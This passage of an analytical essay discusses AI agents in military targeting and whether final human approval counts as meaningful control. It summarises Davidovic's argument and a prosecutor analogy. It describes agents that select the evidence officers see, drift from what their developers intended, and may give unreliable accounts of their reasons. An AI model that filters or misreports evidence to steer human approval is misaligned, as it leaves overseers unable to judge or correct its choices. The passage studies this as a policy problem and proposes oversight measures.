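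A commander might ask an agent to find out which of several trucks holds a hostage. Older software needed people to program such goals in advance. The agent can interpret the request, decide which cameras to trust, send another drone for a closer look and judge when it has enough evidence to report. It may also decide when to ask a person for help. Its memory of earlier missions can make it interpret the same scene differently, so an officer may be unable to tell whether a surprising answer reflects better information or a mistake.

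Davidovic sets a low minimum for human judgment. It must be a meaningful part of the explanation for what happened. She argues that a final human approval may fail even this test. Suppose a police officer gives a prosecutor evidence against a suspect but leaves out a video that proves the suspect was elsewhere. The prosecutor files the charges, but the officer's omission is the main explanation for the wrongful charge. Someone who approves a target based on evidence that an agent selected is in the same position as the prosecutor.

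She does not think testing before deployment solves the problem, because the agent's later choices may be too far from anything its developers or commanders intended. Other AI agents would probably have to do any live supervision. She considers a ban unrealistic and instead recommends better testing, safeguards that no language model can reinterpret, and limits on how far human judgment may be from the outcome. She also advises governments to stop relying on human judgment as the main safeguard where it has become "window dressing".

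The measurable limits in the table would not help with this. A missile that flies for two minutes to a single set of coordinates stays within any cap on area, time or number of attacks, even if an agent chose the coordinates. Under most definitions of control, the missile would count as an ordinary weapon with a human operator.

The prosecutor analogy also suggests a reply, however, because legal systems respond to missing evidence by requiring the police to disclose it, not by dismissing the prosecutor's judgment as worthless. Armies could likewise give the approving officer the original images, the reports that conflict with the agent's conclusion and the power to demand another look. Commanders have always depended on material that their staff selected, as Ekelhof's pilot did. But an agent filters far more material than staff do, and its account of its reasons may be unreliable in a way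 that an analyst's usually isn't.

Requiring an officer to check the evidence for each target would remove much of the speed that makes agents attractive. If an agent proposed 200 targets overnight and an officer spent ten minutes on each, the checks would take more than 33 hours. The army could assign more officers, approve fewer targets or let the checks become a formality. A rule that set a minimum time for each target would be precise, but a tired officer could still spend the ten minutes without properly examining the evidence.
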